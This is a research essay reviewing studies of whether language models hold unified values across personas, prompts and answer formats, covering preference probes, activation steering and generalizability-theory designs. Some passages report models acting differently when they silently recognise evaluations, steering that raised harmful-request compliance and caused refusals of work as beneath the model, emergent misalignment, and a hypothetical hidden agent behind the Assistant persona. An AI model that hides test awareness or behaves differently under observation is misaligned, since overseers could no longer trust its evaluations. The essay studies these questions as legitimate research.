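A model's untrained values are hard to know, so it is hard to tell whether they persist when it plays a role. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *More Than Just Style* by instilling a preference in the model and then telling it to act on the opposite one. They used the Thinking and Feeling types from the Myers–Briggs test, a popular personality questionnaire that many psychologists consider unreliable. Thinking types are supposed to decide by logic and consistency, and Feeling types by personal values and concern for others.

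The researchers trained a Thinking version and a Feeling version of each of four small Llama and Qwen models. They used 12,159 pairs of answers to the same instruction, making one answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The models then did 18 kinds of task, such as interpreting ambiguous replies, choosing between lotteries and haggling over a price. All the choices were hypothetical. In the relevant condition, the researchers prompted a Feeling version to decide like a Thinking type, or the reverse.

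On a personality questionnaire, the models mostly followed the prompt. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B picked the Feeling answer 83 percent of the time without a prompt and 11 percent with the Thinking prompt. Its decisions followed the prompt less closely. In one of the table's two examples, it picks a machine after seeing one result from the first and three from the second. In the other, it picks a lottery.

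| Llama 3.2 3B | Untrained | Feeling version | Untrained, Thinking prompt | Feeling version, Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the machine with fewer past results | 74.3% | 31.3% | 78.6% | 66.3% |
| Picks the riskier lottery | 54.5% | 69.7% | 22.9% | 24.4% |

Liu and colleagues count a trained preference as retained if, after the opposing prompt, the model's result stays on the same side of the untrained version's result. In the machine task, the Feeling version stays below the untrained version's 74.3 percent, so they count its preference as retained. In the lottery task, it moves from above the untrained version's 54.5 percent to below it, so they count its preference as reversed. Of 138 comparisons, they classify 102 (73.9 percent) as retained and 36 (26.1 percent) as reversed. Reversals were most common in individual decisions, at 31 percent, and especially in choices between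 lotteries, where five of the eight comparisons reversed.

The 73.9 percent includes cases where there was nothing to retain, because the researchers count a comparison as retained if either shift is zero. For example, Llama 3.1 8B always took the faster of two travel routes, whatever its training or prompt, and this adds two retained comparisons. At least 25 of the 102 retained comparisons are of this kind, and without them the share falls to about 68 percent.

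However, the reversals are less convincing than they look. The Thinking and Feeling prompts each cut the untrained Llama's choice of risky lotteries from 54.5 to about 23 percent, so apparently either personality prompt made this model cautious. The Feeling version's drop below 54.5 percent is therefore not evidence that an instruction to be logical overrode a trained preference. A fairer test compares the trained and untrained models under the same prompt. The Feeling version then still takes slightly more risks, 24.4 against 22.9 percent, and training had moved it in the same direction.

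By this comparison, the trained tendency keeps its original direction in 41 of the 42 published cases for interpreting texts, compared with 33 under the researchers' own criterion. For individual decisions, it keeps its direction in about four in five cases, excluding those with no difference. Many of the remaining differences are tiny, but their direction is more consistent than readers would infer from the headline figure.

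It is less clear whether the effects that survived reflect values. The Feeling version of Llama 3.1 8B began 96 percent of its answers in one interpretation task with "uncertain", and Feeling versions asked more questions before accepting a film recommendation. A habit of hedging could explain both. The effects also don't obviously reflect a single attitude. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B avoided the machine it knew little about but preferred the riskier lottery. A person can consistently dislike unknown odds and enjoy known ones, but a preference for empathy gives no reason to expect that combination.

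Training also changes the network's weights, which the model uses in every role, so on almost any account some effect should remain under an opposing prompt. The study shows that an instruction doesn't eliminate a trained tendency. It would support unified values only if the same trade-off persisted across many different tasks.

### Finding a preference signal

A model's behaviour under a persona prompt does not show how it arrives at the role's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal representations of two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

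The researchers first showed the model pairs of tasks and had it choose which one in each pair to complete, so the choices concerned its own work. The 6,000 tasks included coding questions, stories, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers then used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility for each task from these choices.

Next they showed the model each task by itself and recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's message. The activations at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

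û = w·x + b

The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b so that û came as close as possible to the fitted utilities of 4,000 tasks. They call w the preference vector. On tasks not used to fit the probe, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left out a whole topic, such as fiction, and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

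A probe could score this well without detecting a preference. If Gemma disliked harmful requests, a probe that only recognised harmful requests would predict many of its choices. To test how well a task's content alone predicts choices, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning. The encoder takes no part in Gemma's or Qwen's choices, so its numbers can't contain a signal of what those models prefer in a given situation. The encoder probe did worse than the original probe on both models, and the gap was larger on unfamiliar topics. However, the encoder probe does more than describe the text, because the researchers fitted it to the same utilities and it learned which kinds of text tend to rank high.

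A stricter check keeps the task the same and changes the preference. When the prompt included "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the model's choices changed, and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with them, with a correlation of about 0.95. In another version, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence, about a particular interest, differed between conditions. The task that matched the interest ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma.

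To test whether the signal affects choices, the researchers used activation steering. While Gemma read two tasks, they added a multiple of the preference vector to its activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. At the maximum strength, 6 percent of the typical size of the activations, Gemma chose the first task about 1 percent of the time when the multiple was negative and about 99 percent of the time when it was positive. Steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers picked the 6 percent limit after looking at the results, so these figures may slightly overstate the method's effectiveness. More importantly, the same methods produced no comparable effect on Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

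The vector also does more than one would expect if it represented only a preference between tasks. The probe scores true statements higher than false ones. Steering Gemma with the vector on every word raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, and in open conversation positive steering sometimes made it refuse work as beneath it. The signal might represent something like "good in the present situation", which would include preferred tasks among other things.

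### The Assistant's probe and the villain's choices

Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician who finds prose a waste of time, a slacker who wants whatever takes least effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They fitted new utilities for each persona. These prompts probably changed the model's choices far more than a list of demographic facts would have. Including the Assistant's, there were seven sets of utilities, and no two correlated above 0.51. Kross's correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146.

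The main experiment applies the probe fitted to the Assistant, with its weights unchanged, to activations recorded while Gemma plays the villain. The expected result depends on how the network is organised.

| Inside the network | What the Assistant's probe should predict during the villain role |
|---|---|
| One preference signal that ignores the role | The Assistant's ranking, which correlates with the villain's at −0.146 |
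| One signal that follows whichever role is active | The villain's ranking |
| A separate signal for each role | Little about the villain beyond what the two rankings share |

The probe's predictions correlated with the villain's utilities at 0.243. A signal that ignored the role would be very unlikely to produce a positive correlation, so some of what the probe detects must change with the role. The same was true when a probe fitted to any of the seven personas was applied to another. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the second persona's preferences better than the first persona's utilities did.

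For the villain, though, the overlap is modest, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in his utilities. Each probe also remained biased towards the persona it was fitted to. Across pairs of personas other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of that persona, but only 0.43 with those of the persona being played. Fitting a probe to several personas at once improved its predictions for new ones. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation for a persona left out of the fitting rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. The personas therefore seem to share a signal, which in each persona is mixed with much that is specific to it.

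In another test the researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and followed each request with a ready-made answer that fulfilled it. The probe scored the harmless versions 4.52 points higher when Gemma was the Assistant, but scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher when Gemma was the villain. When the text encoder received the same conversations, including the villain prompt, the gap in favor of the harmless versions shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01 but did not reverse. A control persona called Aura, who believes that it has experiences but isn't cruel, also shrank Gemma's gap without reversing it. However, the reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after the answer. Elsewhere the gap narrowed towards zero without changing sign.

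Steering with the Assistant's vector worked in all six personas. On average, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5 percent at the lowest dose to 95 percent at the highest.

### Preference or obedience?

Gilg and colleagues offer several results against the possibility that the vector represents how well a task fits the instructions rather than preferences. The villain prompt tells the model to be cruel, so a signal of compliance would also be high for harmful tasks in that role. But if steering only increased obedience to the persona prompt, positive steering should have pushed the villain towards the harmful task wherever they applied it. When they applied it to the harmless task, the villain chose that task, contrary to his prompt.

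They also tested characters that had no persona prompt. Other researchers had trained eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one, into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted to the ordinary Llama predicted the characters' preferences better than the ordinary Llama's utilities did. For the malicious character, the utilities correlated with its preferences at −0.14 and the probe's predictions at 0.25, both close to the values for the prompted villain. Compliance with a persona prompt can't explain these results, because there was no such prompt.

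These results make simple obedience unlikely, but Gilg and colleagues concede that they don't exclude every alternative. The vector might draw attention to a task, and the model might choose it because it stands out. Researchers could test this by asking Gemma which of two tasks it would *least* like to do and steering one of them upwards. Gemma should name the steered task less often if the vector represents preference, and more often if it draws attention.

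One negative result matters more for unified values. The researchers trained Qwen on cruel answers until it behaved as a sadist without being told to. Probes predicted preferences within each version of the model, with correlations of 0.94 for the default and 0.71 for the sadist. But the correlation was −0.10 when the default's probe was used on the sadist and 0.05 when the sadist's probe was used on the default, so the two characters seem to have had largely separate signals. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model such as Gemma may have to represent its personas in the same space, whereas a larger one can keep them apart. If so, shared machinery could become rarer as models grow. The sadist differed from the prompted villain in both training and model size, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the separation.

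### A shared scale with different ratings

Two personas can share internal machinery and still have different preferences. Similarly, two film critics may both award up to five stars and disagree about every film. Someone who has learned what the stars mean from the first critic's notes can use them to predict the second critic's recommendations, and could change those recommendations by changing the stars in her notes, even though the critics still disagree. In Gilg and colleagues' results for Gemma, the Assistant and the villain partly share a scale but rate the tasks very differently on it.

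Such a scale is compatible with context-bound dispositions, because each role could place outcomes on it differently. It is also compatible with unified values behind a role norm. A model with its own ranking of outcomes could use the scale to work out what Damien Kross would enjoy, much as a novelist judges what a character would do. In that case, the network should also contain a second signal, for the model's own preferences, that stays the same across roles.

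Gilg and colleagues looked for something close to this. They took the probes' predictions for each role, removed the part explained by the utilities of the played persona and of the probe's original persona, and checked whether the remainder resembled the Assistant's utilities. The remainder somewhat resembled them, but it resembled the mathematician's slightly more, and Aura's and the strategist's about as much. They conclude that there is no clear attractor, a single set of preferences towards which all the roles lean.

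This is only weak evidence that no such preferences exist. Fitting a probe to a role's choices doesn't push it to use a signal that has no effect on those choices, just as knowing that an actor dislikes poison doesn't help predict what he will do on stage. To test for these preferences directly, an experimenter could train a new probe to predict the *Assistant's* utilities from activations recorded during the villain role. Since harmful tasks are recognisable from their text, the experimenter would again need to compare the results with those from a text encoder. If Gemma's activations predicted the utilities clearly better than the encoder's output did, the default ranking would still be present while the model chose as the villain. The next step would be to test whether that ranking affects behaviour, for example whether it predicts when the model will drop the role and refuse.

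### Who has the values?

How we interpret these findings depends partly on what we think the Assistant is. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that a network first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. In their view, that character's traits explain most of the behavior users see. They cite earlier versions of this idea, including the role-play view of Shanahan and colleagues.

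The account offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of person would give each answer in the training data, and they expect training to strengthen that character. They also cite evidence from inside GPT-4o, where a feature that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters also controls much of the misbehaviour after such training. They warn, though, that researchers may find it easier to interpret features a model keeps from its earlier training than those it acquires later, which would make the evidence seem to support the account more strongly than it does.

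In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that marks how close the model is to its default character, the Assistant. Characters who are helpful professionals are near the Assistant's end of this axis. According to Marks and colleagues, the axis exists before a model is trained as an assistant, and emotional conversations can move the model away from the Assistant's end. Keeping the activations within a fixed region of the axis made behaviour more stable. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers' training moves a model to a particular region but ties it there only loosely.

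If this is right, the Assistant might have unified values even though the network as a whole does not. The choices the model makes when playing a villain would then be little evidence about the Assistant's values. Contexts that assign no character, such as the request for a Reddit post, are harder for a defender of the Assistant's unified values to explain, because it is unclear whether the Assistant is adapting its style or another character has partly replaced it.

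Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their account leaves out, and they describe two opposite possibilities. In the first, the network is an agent with its own aims that plays the Assistant when doing so serves them. This agent is called a "shoggoth", after an internet drawing of a monster behind a smiling mask. In the second, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

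A single agent behind all the personas would have unified values in the strongest sense. The traces in Liu and colleagues' experiments are compatible with such an agent, but also with the other accounts, since the training could have altered every character at once. The missing attractor in Gemma is modest evidence against it. Such an agent should show itself in choices that have effects outside the role, but no experiment described here offered the model one. A researcher could have a model play a villain who burns down an archive, and give it a tool that appears to delete the user's actual files. An agent with its own values could describe the fire enthusiastically but leave the files alone, or, if its values were bad, delete them even when playing a librarian.

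The remaining view is that the network contains many characters and none of them is privileged. This view fits base models best, and the base model's low score on the value ladders is consistent with it. So is the finding that, in Gemma, the Assistant influenced the other roles no more than the mathematician did. But the Assistant is clearly privileged in another way, because it is the character that appears when the prompt doesn't specify one. Telling Gemma that it was a helpful assistant gave nearly the same utilities as telling it nothing, with a correlation of 0.975. Training can therefore select a default character with fairly steady preferences without making the other characters share them.

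## Combining the tests in one study

Each of these experiments varies one or two factors and holds the rest fixed, but the fixed factors differ between papers. Mazeika and colleagues found orderly preferences when they asked models which of two states of the world they preferred. Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) had models trade points against outcomes such as being shut down, and found coherent preferences in only 10.4 percent of their combinations of model and category. The two groups used different models, outcomes and prompts, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

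*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) held the outcomes and models fixed and varied only the format of the question. This small study, from a research sprint, tested eight models on 15 outcomes, including shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations, and human oversight. In one format, the model made the kind of forced choice that Mazeika and colleagues had used, and in another it predicted such a choice. In two more, it collected points under a rising penalty, described in numbers or in words, and the study recorded where it stopped. In the last, it stated directly how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

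The models' average forced choices and predictions ranked the outcomes almost identically (correlation 0.99). But the forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical cost scale and −0.29 with the verbal one, though Hung can't rule out that the verbal scale was reversed. Differences in format alone could therefore produce much of the disagreement between papers. Hung used one deployment context, always left reasoning on and collected only hypothetical answers, so a test for unified values needs a wider design.

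### Testing every combination

In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of the conditions they vary. They need outcomes that a model can both evaluate and bring about. Small donations to 20 charities would work, because a model can rate a charity, pick which of two it would fund, or send money to one.

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | A plain question, a newsletter, code for a donation page, a briefing for a company's board |
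| Persona | The default Assistant, a librarian, an electrician |
| Reasoning | Off, on |
| Kind of answer | A rating of each charity (stated), a hypothetical choice, a donation that the model makes with a tool (performed) |

Neither job gives much reason to rank the charities differently if the researchers leave out literacy charities. Twenty charities make 190 pairs, or 380 questions with both orders. The first three rows give 24 settings, and each needs both hypothetical and performed choices. With five repeats, the total is 91,200 choices per model, plus 2,400 ratings. To limit the cost, the researchers could tell the model that they will pay out one donation in a hundred, chosen at random.

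Conditions can modify one another's effects, so it is useful to vary them in combination, even though changing one at a time would take fewer trials. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put models in situations with different kinds of pressure and measured how far their answers to value questions moved. Reasoning reduced the effect of economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy by 10 to 14 percent, but increased the effect of danger to the community by 13 percent. Researchers who turned reasoning on in only one of these situations could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

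Averaging over models can also hide an effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and inside software that splits a task among several calls to the model. One such set-up made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8. It also removed the answer options from most of the prompts it sent to the model, so changing the context also changed the question. In the charity study, researchers should analyse each model separately and check that both charities still appear in every prompt.

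### Estimating the shares

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is the standard statistical method for data like these. In essay marking, for example, a mark depends on the pupil, the marker and the topic. Classical test theory puts all variation not due to the pupil into one error term, whereas generalizability theory estimates each source of error separately, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. In this study, the charity corresponds to the pupil and the context to the marker.

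The simplest version covers one model, one persona and one kind of choice. Each complete set of 380 answers yields a fitted utility for every charity. Let X be the utility of outcome o in context c on repeat r:

X(o,c,r) = m + a(o) + d(o,c) + e(o,c,r)

Here m is the overall average, e is noise, and a and d correspond to the earlier μ and δ. A separate context term is unnecessary because fitted utilities average zero in each context.

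Analysis of variance gives a mean square for each source, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of independent comparisons behind it. The expected value of each mean square is a known combination of several variances. The table below gives these expected values for n_c contexts and n_r repeats, and its last column shows a constructed example with four contexts and five repeats.

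| Source | Expected mean square | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | σ²(e) + n_r·σ²(d) + n_c·n_r·σ²(a) | 11.3 |
| Outcome by context | σ²(e) + n_r·σ²(d) | 1.3 |
| Noise | σ²(e) | 0.3 |

The noise variance is 0.3, the outcome-by-context variance is (1.3 − 0.3)/5 = 0.2, and the outcome variance is (11.3 − 1.3)/20 = 0.5. The outcome therefore accounts for 50 percent of the variance, outcome by context for 20 percent, and noise for 30 percent. Without repeats, the last two would merge into a single 50 percent, which a reader could attribute entirely to context or entirely to chance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes this limitation for designs with one observation per combination.

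The generalizability coefficient uses the same variances to estimate how well an average over some contexts and repeats reflects the ordering that holds in all contexts of that kind:

G = σ²(a) / [σ²(a) + σ²(d)/n_c + σ²(e)/(n_c·n_r)]

In the example, one answer set from one context gives a G of 0.50. Repeating that context 100 times raises G only to 0.71, because repetition doesn't reduce the error from using a single context. Five repeats in each of four contexts give 0.88 with a fifth as many answer sets.

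The full study has five conditions, counting the outcome, and so 31 effects (2⁵ − 1). *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) handles the same number with these methods. The effects that involve the outcome deserve the most attention. If the role-norm reading is right, the outcome-by-context effect will be large for choices inside a newsletter and small for real donations, which would appear as a three-way effect of outcome, context and kind of answer. Reasoning needs different treatment because its two settings, "on" and "off", aren't a sample from a larger set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how results change across fixed settings like these.

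### What the shares looked like in practice

Hung applied generalizability theory to the five models that had answered enough questions:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome, shared by all models and formats | 17.9% |
| Outcome by model | 2.7% |
| Outcome by format | 29.7% |
| Outcome by model and format | 18.6% |
| Noise between repeats | 31.1% |

Hung's main result is that 87.6 percent of what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's depends on the format. That figure compares the second row with the fourth, so it measures differences between models, but a model can have unified values that every other model shares. To measure how stable a typical model's own ordering is, we should compare the sum of the first two rows (20.6 percent) with the sum of the next two (48.3 percent). By this measure, about 70 percent of the variance that isn't noise depends on the format,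 which is less than 87.6 percent but still a large share.

The formats differ in more than wording, though. In a forced choice, a model picks the better outcome, while on a cost scale it states how much cost it will accept for points, so even a model with firm values might score outcomes differently on the two. Some results also showed very little variation. Gemini gave exactly zero for 96 percent of the exchange rates, and Hung then rescaled each model's scores within each format, which magnifies the few exceptions. Still, dropping any one format left the 87.6 percent figure between 81 and 93 percent.

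Missing answers are also a problem. Claude refused 18.4 percent of the questions and was excluded from the analysis. Counting refusals as identical answers would make a model that often refuses look stable, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats variability as undefined when a model gives too few valid answers. In the charity study, the refusal rate in each context would itself be a result.

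Having many answers also can't make up for having too few conditions. Gringras scored 60,112 answers but used four benchmarks, and the resulting generalizability coefficient of 0.251 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Four contexts are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real study would do better with 20 contexts and one or two repeats in most of them. It would also need to list which charities change places.

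### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of answer to the same 5,144 situations, taken from four existing question sets. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs shown in both orders, and wrote their own responses without seeing any options. The study tested 35 model configurations, 20 trained as assistants and 15 base models. All of the choices were hypothetical.

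In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When the model wrote freely, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control, so an average of the three results would not accurately describe any of them.

To compare the kinds of answer more generally, the researchers converted each into a ranking of Schwartz's ten values. Across the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The two lower correlations are consistent with context-bound dispositions, but the scoring may also have produced them. Ratings and choices concern the same ready-made responses, so any error in scoring those responses affects both rankings in the same way. Free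 answers had to be scored separately, and the main scorer found no value in nearly half of them.

Chetvergov and colleagues also specify when they would call a claim supported. Every question set must yield at least 80 percent valid answers and 80 usable situations. The effect must be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, point the same way in at least three of the four sets, and keep its direction when any one set is left out.

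Ten of the 17 configurations passed the test of whether ratings predict choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. No configuration passed the test of whether all three kinds of answer express the same values, because none had enough scorable text in every set. The researchers treat this as missing evidence, not as proof that the values differ.

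The charity study could use these rules, with contexts in place of question sets. It would also have to ask each question more than once, because Chetvergov and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature 0 and so couldn't separate the effect of the format from noise.

### Separating preferences from errors

A variance share can't show whether a model values something different in another context or merely chooses less carefully there. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. They had three open-weight models play three kinds of two-player game against scripted partners whose rules the prompt disclosed. In each round a model picked a number from 0 to 10, which affected its own earnings, its partner's earnings and an environmental score. The researchers describe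 what the model values with one formula for all the games:

U = w₁·[(1 − a)·own + a·other] − w₂·|own − other| + w₃·environment

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ cover money, inequality and the environment, and a is altruism, the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. A second formula describes how the model turns values into choices. Leaving aside limited planning and a tendency to repeat the last move, it is

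P(x) = (1 − ε)·exp(β·V(x)) / Σ exp(β·V(y)) + ε/11

where V(x) is the expected utility of action x, the sum runs over all 11 actions y, β measures how closely choices follow the utilities, and ε is the chance of a lapse, in which the model picks at random.

Suppose each token a player contributes to a common pot returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token therefore costs the player 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8. If only money matters, and the player puts weight a on the partner's payoff and 1 − a on its own, contributing is worthwhile when −0.4·(1 − a) + 0.8·a > 0, or a > 1/3. A perfectly selfish model (a = 0) should contribute nothing. If it lapses in half its rounds, it will contribute 2.5 tokens on average, which researchers who ignored errors might mistake for mild generosity.

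The models also answered 15 standard choice tasks from economics and psychology, which the researchers adapted or designed to measure the same preferences. Without persona instructions, all three models showed altruism of about one half in these tasks but close to zero in every game. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games. Poor planning can't explain all of this, because the gap remained in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan.

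Results from the games were more consistent with one another. The researchers gave the models 23 personas with known priorities, fitted the formulas to choices in one game, and used them to predict choices in another. In most comparisons the predictions were at least as accurate as those of an ideal planner that knew the persona's instructions. But each persona had the same instructions in every game, so part of this consistency shows only that an instruction has similar effects in similar settings. Even then, the effects sometimes differed between games. A persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

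These results suggest dispositions that each apply to one kind of situation, such as games for money, more than a single set of values that guides behavior in both questionnaires and games. A role norm could also produce these results, since people expect players to try to win. Abels and colleagues also concede that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors, because different combinations of the two can fit the same choices.

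In the charity study, researchers could fit one set of utilities to all contexts, letting only β and ε vary between them, and then fit separate utilities for each context. If the separate utilities predicted choices in new prompts no better than the shared set, the contexts would differ only in how noisy the model's choices are. If they predicted clearly better, noise alone would not explain the differences.

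### Weighing the results together

Even a complete study will produce some results that favor unified values and others that favor context-bound dispositions. Researchers can weigh each result with a likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In the example below, a model makes coherent choices within one context, but its exchange rates change between contexts. All the probabilities are assumptions.

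| Result | Unified values | Context-bound dispositions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are coherent within one context | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Exchange rates are not stable across contexts | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Both, if independent given each reading | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Coherence within one context is only weak evidence for unified values, because context-bound dispositions would also produce it. The unstable exchange rates are stronger evidence, and they count against unified values. Together, these results would lower a reader's probability of unified values from 50 percent to about 28 percent, or from 75 percent to about 53 percent.

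Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two results are independent under each reading. They probably aren't, because both come from the same fitted utilities. Under unified values, exchange rates differ between contexts mainly because of noise, and a model with coherent choices has little noise. If the chance of unstable rates in a coherent model with unified values is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the chance under context-bound dispositions stays at 0.7, the combined ratio falls to 0.19.

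The conclusion depends just as much on the assumed probabilities. Exchange rates are very sensitive to small errors, so 0.4 might be a fairer estimate than 0.2, which would make the ratio 0.76. Unified values masked by a role norm might also predict the two results with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The product would then be 0.48, slightly higher than the 0.42 for context-bound dispositions, and the evidence would count only against unified values that are expressed in every role.

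Simulation can replace some of this guesswork. Hung generated 200 artificial studies in which each model had one fixed set of preferences, whatever the format. On average, noise alone made 28 percent of the model-specific signal appear to depend on the format. This share never exceeded 44 percent in the simulations, but it was 87.6 percent in the real data. Researchers could simulate context-bound models in the same way and count how often each kind of model produces the whole set of results, which would account for any dependence between the results. They would still have to decide how strongly context affects a simulated model.

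### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether they had been in an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluation contexts and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But Opus 4.6 brought this up unprompted less often than Opus 4.5 did, at a rate of 2.3 percent compared with 11.0 percent.

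*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open-weight models. Probes distinguished benchmark prompts from real users' prompts better than chance, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign that it recognized a test. The probes may partly detect the style of benchmark questions, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested.

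*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it, and acting on it. It cites experiments in which steering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. Recognizing a test could therefore distort the results of a study of values. If a model notices the test only in the plain questionnaire and chooses more respectably there, its values will look context-bound. If it notices the test everywhere, its choices may look more unified than they are in ordinary use.

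One common check for test awareness is to discard answers whose written reasoning mentions a test and recalculate the results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the effect of preference cues and reports that the awareness models mentioned did not explain the main difference between conditions. But this check misses cases where a model recognizes a test and doesn't mention it. Researchers could also add "this is an evaluation" to half the prompts in every context of the charity study. If the sentence changed the rankings, or how much they differed between contexts, awareness would be part of the explanation.

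It also helps to measure preferences when the task doesn't seem to be about them. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), users asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models picked an activity more often if they had rated it higher in a separate conversation. The combined study could have users make the same request about two charities, then compare the picks with the openly stated rankings.

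### Training for consistent answers

Developers' later training may reward a model for answering value questions the same way each time. This is a problem if the training makes only the answers consistent. If the ordering in those answers also guides the model's real donations, the model has unified values.

Zhang and colleagues found that training models as assistants narrowed the spread of their answers to value questions. But in Chetvergov and colleagues' data, the differences between base models and their assistant versions were not statistically significant after correction. Many base models also failed to answer in a usable format, which makes such comparisons difficult.

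Running the charity study on successive versions of one model would be a useful check. Heidari and colleagues used successive versions of Olmo 3, whose developer publishes the base model and versions from several later training stages. If the outcome-by-context share falls from stage to stage in ratings and hypothetical choices but not in real donations, training has mostly standardized the answers. The hypothetical choices should include invented charities, since a model can't have learned a standard answer about those.

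### Choosing which contexts should not matter

The analysis depends on which contexts the experimenter decides shouldn't change the ordering. If they differ only in typeface, the model's values will look unified. Adding a briefing for a company with ties to one charity will produce reversals, but these don't show that the model's values are context-bound, because the briefing gives it a reason to change the ordering. Trhlik and colleagues also warn that the plain question is itself one framing among several.

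*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* suggests that differently worded prompts measure the same thing only if they keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same. Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to open answers, which also required a change in scoring, shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. But limiting wording checks to such minor variations would exclude newsletters and real donations, and therefore most of the evidence that could distinguish the two readings.

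Researchers could instead ask a group of people, before running any model, whether each context gives a good reason to rank the charities differently. They would publish the list and the answers, then calculate the variance shares separately for contexts that nearly everyone considers irrelevant, contexts that most people consider irrelevant, and all contexts. If the ordering changes substantially even in the first set, the finding doesn't depend on the experimenter's view of which contexts are relevant. If it changes only when all contexts are included, the people who judged the added contexts relevant may have been right. The same people could also predict which charity each context should favour, much like the audience-expectation control for Reddit posts, and the researchers could check whether the model's choices moved in that direction.
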